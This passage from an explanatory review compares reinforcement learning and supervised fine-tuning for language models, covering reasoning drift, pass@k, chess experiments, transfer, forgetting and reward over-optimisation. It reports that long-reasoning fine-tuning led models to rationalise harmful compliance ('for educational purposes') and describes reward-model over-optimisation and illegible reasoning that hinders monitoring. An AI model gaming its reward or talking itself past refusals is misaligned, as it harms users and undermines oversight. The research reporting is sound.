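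| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model far better at following instructions and answering general requests, while reinforcement learning mostly improved its mathematics and code. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples also closed most of the gap between the base model's mathematics score and R1-Zero's, but this gain depended on reinforcement learning, which had produced the examples.

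The new round of reinforcement learning also rewarded the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept language mixing under control, whereas mixing grew steadily worse without it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. Guo and colleagues caution that R1's lively use of "I" comes from the style they chose for the examples and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

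### Language drift

Mixing languages is one form of language drift, in which models trained with RLVR develop odd or unreadable language in their reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), Sullivan and Koller studied why this happens. One of their examples, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Drift annoys users and makes it harder for developers to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

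Sullivan and Koller define a model's drift as KL(human, model), averaged over prompts. Here "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, which they treat as fixed but unknown. Suppose people use two wordings equally often to explain a solution, and both lead to the right answer. If the model uses one of them with probability 0.001, its drift is 2.8. If that probability is one in a million, the drift is 6.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The reward stays at 1 in every case because it depends only on the answer.

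This is the idea behind their proof that RLVR allows unlimited drift. They also prove that drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. If the loss on the examples never rises above its starting value, no text that the examples might contain can become arbitrarily improbable. The limit may be extremely loose, though, because a text that makes up a millionth of the example distribution contributes only a millionth of its own loss to the average. Its probability can fall enormously with little effect on that average.

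The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The human distribution, the example distribution and every model give each possible text at least some probability.
- The vocabulary and the length of texts are finite.
- The reward depends only on the final answer, and for each prompt some answers are more likely to be correct than others.
- Training is any sequence of models in which the average reward never falls or, for supervised fine-tuning, the loss never rises.

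The last assumption is very broad, since it includes sequences that no real algorithm would follow. The result for RLVR therefore shows that the reward doesn't prevent drift, but Sullivan and Koller say it doesn't show that RLVR causes drift. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training tends to keep a model close to its starting point, which suggests that RLVR may not cause drift.

A third theorem is that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model also "drifts" when it stops giving wrong answers that people would give. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much a given cap lowers the reward, and they didn't test it. DeepSeek's language reward suggests that the reduction can be small.

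Their experiments tested the narrower idea that drift appears when a task is new to the base model. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, five times with each method. They then gave three other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict which answer it would lead to. They counted the reasoning as more legible the more often these predictions were correct.

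| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility of RLVR reasoning compared with supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training counts a correct answer even if the model then failed to stop and invented another question. Qwen could already solve most of the problems before training, and its reasoning stayed as legible after RLVR as after supervised fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave nearly the same differences in legibility. The RLVR-trained versions of Llama were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the supervised versions were, and the same was true of Gemma, so separate runs seem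 to change a model's reasoning in different ways. With only three models and one dataset, however, something else about Qwen could explain why its reasoning stayed legible.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

The contrast between Qwen and the other two models assumes that reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a model something new. Researchers have disputed this since 2025. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

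pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance per try has a pass@1 of 2%, but a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k with a large k measures whether the model can solve the problem at all in a realistic number of attempts. Training can move the two in opposite directions, as in this example with two problems:

| | Chance per try, problem A | Chance per try, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
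|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than their starting models when given one or a few attempts, but worse when given tens or hundreds. The table shows one of the researchers' own runs, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems.

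| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another team had trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. The base models' correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself.

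Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it can already write, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. This was partly because its responses became less varied. Sampling the trained model more randomly helped somewhat, but the base model still did better with many attempts. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on responses from DeepSeek-R1 raised another Qwen model's pass@k at every k they tested.

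They limit the conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or tasks with many turns might change it. They also acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a correct solution, but they tested k only up to 1,024.

Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model overtook an 8-billion-parameter one at 32 attempts and a 14-billion-parameter one at about 200. Few people would conclude that the smallest model was the most capable. Xu and colleagues think the smallest model tries more varied strategies, so a fall in pass@k after reinforcement learning may partly reflect a loss of variety rather than skill.

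### Longer and harder training

In reply to Yue and colleagues, several researchers argue that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training is long enough or the problems are hard enough. Sullivan and Koller cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on prolonged training, as evidence that models develop new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, describe two more replies from 2025. One found that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones, and the other found sudden breakthroughs on some problems but complete failure on others.

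The failures occur because a model trained with ordinary RLVR learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that introducing problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can overcome this. Puzzles of intermediate difficulty did so in Prakash and Buvanesh's network experiment.

Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the base model gets each one right 2% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 125,000 attempts, and its pass@100 is below 0.1%. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model solves the whole problem 51% of the time. The base model could already get each step right occasionally, but it solved the whole problem too rarely to be useful in practice. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

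Results from frontier models are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "nothing new". Sullivan and Koller credit reinforcement learning with most of the recent progress in reasoning, including solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. A result that mathematicians had failed to find is new in the ordinary sense. It doesn't settle the technical question, though, because nobody knows how likely a base model would be to find the same argument in a very large number of attempts.

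### A controlled test with chess

It is hard to know what an ordinary language model learned in pretraining, because the data is vast and varied. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by training small language models entirely on chess. They could control everything the models saw, and a known solution gave the right move at every step.

Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Four tokens described each move: the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature, such as check. Training followed the usual stages:

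1. **Pretraining.** The models learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection had 54 billion tokens, and the researchers removed every game that passed through a position used in later training or testing.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The models trained on 33,000 puzzles with artificial reasoning. To make it, the researchers sampled possible continuations from a pretrained model, merged those with the same opening moves into a tree, and wrote the tree out branch by branch. The correct solution followed.
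3. **Reinforcement learning.** The models practised on about 62,000 puzzles with GRPO. They earned 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

Supervised fine-tuning on solutions alone raised pass@1 at every model size, but for larger models, examples with reasoning gave a higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles. The researchers therefore fine-tuned on examples with reasoning before all reinforcement learning.

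They then compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning across four model sizes. The results fitted a joint scaling law, a formula that predicts the pass@1 score from both stages:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

C is the number of calculations used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the predicted score when C is 10²⁰, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C. If f were 40% and g were 6 points, the predicted score would be 34% when C is 10¹⁹.

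A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest amount of compute. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.84), while model size had a weaker effect. The formula is a straight-line approximation to a curve that eventually flattens, so it applies only while a model still has plenty of room to improve.

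The best split of a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the budget's size. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because reinforcement learning improved weak models little. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. These splits apply to pass@1. For the larger models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 almost flat or slightly lower, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, and further pretraining often raised it more.

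To see how reinforcement learning had changed the models, Shen and colleagues measured the probability of every legal move before and after training, averaged over 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle. If training only sharpened the existing probabilities, it would act like raising each one to the same power and rescaling them to sum to 1. Squaring 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, for example, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. Sharpening makes the most likely move more likely but never changes the order of the moves. Sharpening of this kind described the average trend but fitted individual positions only moderately well.

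On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which sharpening alone could not do. But it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 barely changed.

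The finding partly supports both sides of the dispute. The model rarely plays a correct move that has a 2% probability, but the move would appear in 87% of sets of 100 tries, so it would count as already known in a pass@100 test. Reinforcement learning made such moves usable, which matters a great deal to anyone who gets only one answer.

The models' written reasoning also came to include better moves and more alternatives. It did not extend further ahead, and the models still had difficulty with lines of more than five moves.

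Chess is much simpler than language, because each puzzle has one designated solution and the model needs no knowledge of the world. As a check, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 versions saved during pretraining. Longer pretraining again led to faster improvement during reinforcement learning and higher scores after it. This test covered only the scaling pattern, so the evidence about rare moves comes from chess alone.

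## What carries over to new tasks and what is forgotten

Users eventually send a model out-of-distribution requests, which differ from its training data in their rules, subject or difficulty. A model can handle these badly even if it does well on familiar requests. Training can also damage skills the model already had, an effect called forgetting. In the first comparisons in 2025, reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and caused less forgetting. Later experiments have largely supported the result on forgetting, but they trace much of the difference on new tasks to the choice of examples and the length of training.

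### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In their card game, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. With a jack, a 2, a 3 and a 4, for example, the training rule allows 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 = 24, while the new rule requires a different equation, such as (11 − 2 − 3) × 4 = 24.

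The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with PPO, using the same amount of compute for each.

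| Test with changed rules | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, but the navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model.

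Changes in appearance gave a similar result. When the model was trained on black cards and tested on red ones, its score rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with supervised fine-tuning. After the model was trained on routes in New York, its score in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with supervised fine-tuning.

The supervised model clearly got worse, but the gains from reinforcement learning in the card game were modest. The model trained with reinforcement learning still failed 85% of the text games under the new rules. Its gain also depended on the number of rounds of feedback, in which a program checked each answer and let the model try again. The score under the new rules rose by 6.0 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

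Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not score. Too much supervised fine-tuning was also harmful, because reinforcement learning could not then stop the model from applying the old rule. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without any supervised stage, so the need for one depends on the starting model.

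### A prompt that never varied

Every supervised example for the card game contained the same sentence giving the card values, so a model could ignore that sentence without increasing its loss. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explained the failure, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

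Researchers trained a Qwen model to solve Sokoban by writing "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt told it to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, it solved no puzzles. They then built a "fake" test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, nearly as many as with the original prompt, so it could still play the game but was ignoring the new instruction.

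To remedy this, the researchers varied the instructions by replacing the four move names in each training example with random words and explaining in the prompt what each word meant. Separately, they tried training examples that included written reasoning before the answer. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in Sokoban.

| Training | Original prompt | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes | Fake test |
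|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Written reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varied prompts solved the problem of new instructions but did not help with harder puzzles. Written reasoning helped with both, and combining it with varied prompts worked best. In the card game with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, the combination solved 89% of games, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. Simply applying the old rule does not explain every result, though, because the Qwen model trained on answers only solved about a quarter of card games under some new rules and only 1% in the fake version.

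These results show that supervised fine-tuning can generalise if using the rules helps the model fit the examples, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning. The written reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Their reinforcement learning runs may also have been weak, since they left a Llama model solving only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% after the best supervised training. But in card games with five cards, which were harder than any in training, that Llama model did better after reinforcement learning (37%) than after supervised training (23%).

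### Training length, data quality and model strength

Stopping training too early can also make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved a lot at mathematics but little in some other subjects, and had become worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics does not transfer.

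The researchers then continued training for eight passes. On many tests outside mathematics, performance fell at first, then recovered and eventually rose above the base model's. Responses lengthened as performance fell and shortened as it recovered. In the very long early responses, the model kept exploring unproductive ideas, while its later responses were more accurate.

Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number and size of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a difficult science test, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Overfitting became pronounced only with both 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased.

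The data also mattered, as these results for the 14-billion-parameter model show:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following format instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
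| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A simple arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions answered the same questions as the first two datasets, but some skipped steps, and training on the human-written solutions made the model worse on all four tests. The arithmetic game taught almost no mathematics, yet training on it improved the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Weaker models benefited less. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long, which suggests that it had copied the style of the reasoning without learning to use it.

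The same training made the models comply with more harmful requests, often after rationalising them with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 67% of responses to harmful requests after training with long reasoning, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning and 6% before training. The mathematics was the same in both datasets, so the reasoning style is the likelier cause. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as one.

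They also compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same base model, prompts, batch size and number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim supervised fine-tuning is better overall, because the two methods used different total amounts of compute and GRPO's results depend heavily on the reward. The supervised model also learned from complete solutions by a larger model, whereas the GRPO model learned from scores for its own attempts.

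### How far reinforcement learning transfers

Gains from reinforcement learning can also carry over poorly to new tasks. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in the others. Across ten runs, scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but the average change in the unfamiliar ones ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to move around a grid world lowered its online shopping score from 29 to 10.

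Transfer within one environment was much stronger. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the same model's score on hard ones from 17 to 78. The easy and hard tasks involved the same kinds of pages and actions, whereas a new environment changed what the agent could see and do. The study shows that reinforcement learning does not guarantee general skill, but it did not include supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot show which method transfers better.

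### Better transfer but less variety

Results on checkable puzzles are weak evidence of how well a general assistant handles new requests. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied summarisation and instruction following, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. For example, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. Models trained with RLHF generalised better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, especially when the test data differed greatly from the training data.

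The improvement came with a loss of variety. The RLHF model's responses to the same prompt were much more alike. By some measures, its responses to different prompts were more alike too, so the model had drifted towards one way of writing.

This matters little to someone who wants a single reliable summary, but someone who asks for ten party ideas may get ten versions of one idea. These were 2023 models, so the size of the effect may differ in current assistants. However, the fall in pass@k that Yue and colleagues found after RLVR suggests that the problem is not confined to rewards based on human preferences.

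### How much a model forgets

Fine-tuning a general assistant for one narrow task can weaken its other abilities, including ordinary conversation. In an example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in meals responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. The researchers compared 19 fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or programming, and the researchers trained the other three on nutrition. On average, the fine-tuned models scored 33 points lower on general abilities. The nutrition models answered in the user's language only 2% of the time, compared with 77% before fine-tuning.

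To see whether reinforcement learning avoids this, Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on others, including mathematics and safety. Both methods made two passes through the same prompts. Supervised fine-tuning used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last two columns give its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, which was 41.6% before training.

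| Training task | Gain on the task, supervised / RL | Average loss on other tasks, supervised / RL | Win rate after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 18.4 points | 27.8 / 3.4 points | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 14.6 points | 38.5 / −0.2 points | 11.6% | 41.2% |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 60.4 points | 36.4 / −0.5 points | 0.0% | 42.0% |

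A negative loss means a small improvement. Supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles left the model useless for general requests, whereas reinforcement learning taught it more arithmetic and left its general ability intact. When trained to follow instructions, the model learned more from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning, so part of the larger loss with supervised fine-tuning could reflect the larger gain. In a further test, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but supervised fine-tuning then did not reach the same score on the new task, even with ten passes over the data.

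Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. They gave both methods the same prompts and trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings. They kept the versions with the best combinations of new and old skills. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and six unrelated tests measured the old skills.

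As models improved at a new task, their old skills stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning. The decline was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss of old skills. The pattern also held for a robot-control model that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general skills but lost them in much the same way during supervised fine-tuning.

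The comparison did not equalise the source of the responses or the amount of computing. The supervised examples for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, whose style differs from Qwen's, and reinforcement learning generated 64 responses per prompt, which took far more computing than supervised fine-tuning. The results therefore compare the two methods as developers usually use them.

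### Distance from the old model

Shenfeld and colleagues found that, of the measurements they tried, the KL divergence between the old and new models on prompts from the new task best predicted forgetting under both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Because it uses only prompts from the new task, a developer can calculate it without testing every old skill.

The researchers studied forgetting most closely in a toy task with a small neural network. The network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The researchers measured forgetting by testing whether the network could still recognise items of clothing, which it had learned earlier. In this task, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training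 method they used, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In language models, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71%.

In the refund example, two equally accurate models can be at very different distances from the starting model. The starting model gave the curt correct reply (A) a probability of 0.5, the polite correct reply (B) 0.2 and the wrong reply (C) 0.3. The closest fully correct policy drops C and keeps the ratio of A to B. Its distance from the starting model, KL(new, old), is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. A model that copies only B is equally accurate, but its distance is −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

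Those figures use KL(new, old), the direction in the theorem about where reinforcement learning ends up. The prediction of forgetting uses KL(old, new), which is infinite for both policies because the old model sometimes wrote C and the new ones never do. If each policy still writes C 1% of the time, both directions give finite values:

| Policy | A: curt but right | B: polite and right | C: wrong | KL(new, old) | KL(old, new) |
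|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest policy with 99% accuracy | 0.707 | 0.283 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Copying mostly B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 2.66 |

Both directions of KL divergence rank the policies in the same order. In the toy task they also predicted forgetting almost equally well, with R-squared values of 0.96 for KL(old, new) and 0.93 for KL(new, old). But the policy closest to the old one mostly gives the curt reply, so a developer who wants courteous replies has to accept a larger distance from the old policy.

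If distance causes forgetting, supervised fine-tuning on the right examples should cause little of it. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate ideal labels, which kept the network's own preferences among the correct digits. If the network had been three times as likely to answer 2 as 8, 2 appeared as the label three times as often as 8. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This test is hard to repeat with language models because nobody can list all the correct responses to a typical prompt.

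Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(old, new) and forgetting across two small language models, three tasks and three training methods. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in a small Llama model without any loss of other skills. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions produced a smaller divergence of 61.1 in the same model, but its scores on other skills fell by 26 points. KL divergence may therefore be more useful for comparing runs on the same task than for comparing different tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a shift on the new task damages old skills.

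### Which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, any of which could explain why it causes less forgetting. In most cases, the KL penalty does not seem to be the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and still found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO, forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

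Another possible explanation is the advantage, which makes the model learn from its bad responses as well as its good ones. Lai and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2025, but two experiments count against it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' four-way comparison on science questions, forgetting followed the same pattern as distance from the starting model. Both depended on who wrote the responses, and learning from incorrect ones made little difference. Chen and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE, without GRPO's advantage calculation, learned less than GRPO on most tasks but usually forgot just as little. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was a partial exception. When trained on instructions, it lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO.

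That leaves on-policy data, which has to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct responses that the models had written before training began, and the models still forgot a great deal. After training on its own old answers to knowledge questions, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 35 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points with GRPO. As a model changes during training, its old responses become less like what it would write now.

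This result seems to conflict with the usual account of the two directions of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can drop good responses with little penalty, so one might expect it to drop old skills first. Chen and colleagues explored this conflict in a simulation where one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old task to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning forgot slightly more. It lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task, while supervised fine-tuning lost 0.64.

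The result reversed when the policy had two peaks, one on the old task and another that could move to the new one. Supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the overlap because it took some probability from the old peak to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the first almost untouched. A language model that can already do many things is probably closer to the two-peak case. But when the researchers placed the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well.

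In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a way that training on correct examples can cause errors elsewhere. For example, a teacher may always answer 2 + 2 with "four" rather than "4". Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy this preference, while a reward for correctness gives both answers the same score.

Suppose a model has two wordings for "yes" and two for "no". On a question from an old task, both wordings of "no" score 1.0 and both wordings of "yes" score 0.8, so the model correctly answers no. It then trains on a new task whose teacher uses one wording of "yes" much more often than the other but uses both wordings of "no" equally. If the preference for one wording carries over to the old question, it might shift the scores of the two "yes" wordings to 1.3 and 0.3. Their average is still 0.8, but the model now wrongly answers yes because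 one wording of "yes" has the highest score.

Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple classifier even if every example is correct, whereas reinforcement learning keeps perfect accuracy under the same conditions. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between wordings, that the teacher's preference between them is stronger for one answer than for the other, and that updates use exact averages instead of noisy samples. Real language models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the proof identifies a possible cause of forgetting but does not establish how much forgetting is due to style.

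### Supervised fine-tuning that forgets less

If training on a model's newly generated responses protects old skills, developers can add such responses to supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new responses at the start of each pass through the data, then fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. These models did as well as or better on the new task than models given ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and they forgot little or nothing. Generating responses once per pass is simpler than generating them after every update. Fine-tuning on responses saved from a reinforcement learning run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself.

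These methods need a way to check the responses and a model that sometimes answers correctly. Developers who have only a teacher's examples can instead change the loss. Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helped with new instructions, but less than varying the prompts did, and it sometimes reduced performance on the original task.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, change how much each token counts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives every token a weight of 1. Wu and colleagues' correction uses the token's probability, q, as the weight, which also plays down surprising tokens that carry the new skill. Sabbaghi and colleagues asked which weights would teach the most for a given KL divergence from the starting model. Their answer compares the model's confidence in a token with the teacher's. Since the teacher's confidence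 is usually unknown, they replace it with a constant, 0.93:

weight = q × [ ln(0.93 / 0.07) − ln(q / (1 − q)) ], or 0 if this is negative

| Token's probability | Ordinary fine-tuning | Wu and colleagues' correction | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

InfoSFT gives the most weight to tokens that are plausible under the model but that it does not yet predict confidently. On science questions from Shenfeld and colleagues' study, it balanced learning new skills with keeping old ones better than the other two methods did, across a range of learning rates and training lengths. It still gives little weight to a token with a probability of 0.01, so it may be slow to teach the model things that are very unlikely under its current predictions.

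Developers can also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and use it together with the original. Tang and colleagues have the fine-tuned model answer first, then show its answer to the original model, which writes the final response. The original model can use a correct calculation from that answer but reply in the user's language. If the fine-tuned model responds to a simple hello with an invented carbohydrate value, the original can ignore it. Across their 19 pairs of models, this method kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning on average and recovered 94% of the lost general ability. It needs no further training, but both models must respond to every request.

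## What goes wrong when the reward or the examples are flawed

Reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit unnoticed errors in the reward, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy the flaws in its examples. With either method, flawed training on one narrow kind of task can also change how the model behaves outside that task.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

When a policy trains against a reward model, its responses usually improve at first. If training goes on too long, the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

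Tracking the effect with human raters would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, then used PPO to raise the proxy score of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Because the gold model could score any response, the researchers could track true quality, as the gold model defined it, throughout training.

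The gold score rose, peaked and fell. It closely followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting model scores 0. A higher α means a larger gain, and a higher β means an earlier and lower peak. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
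| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
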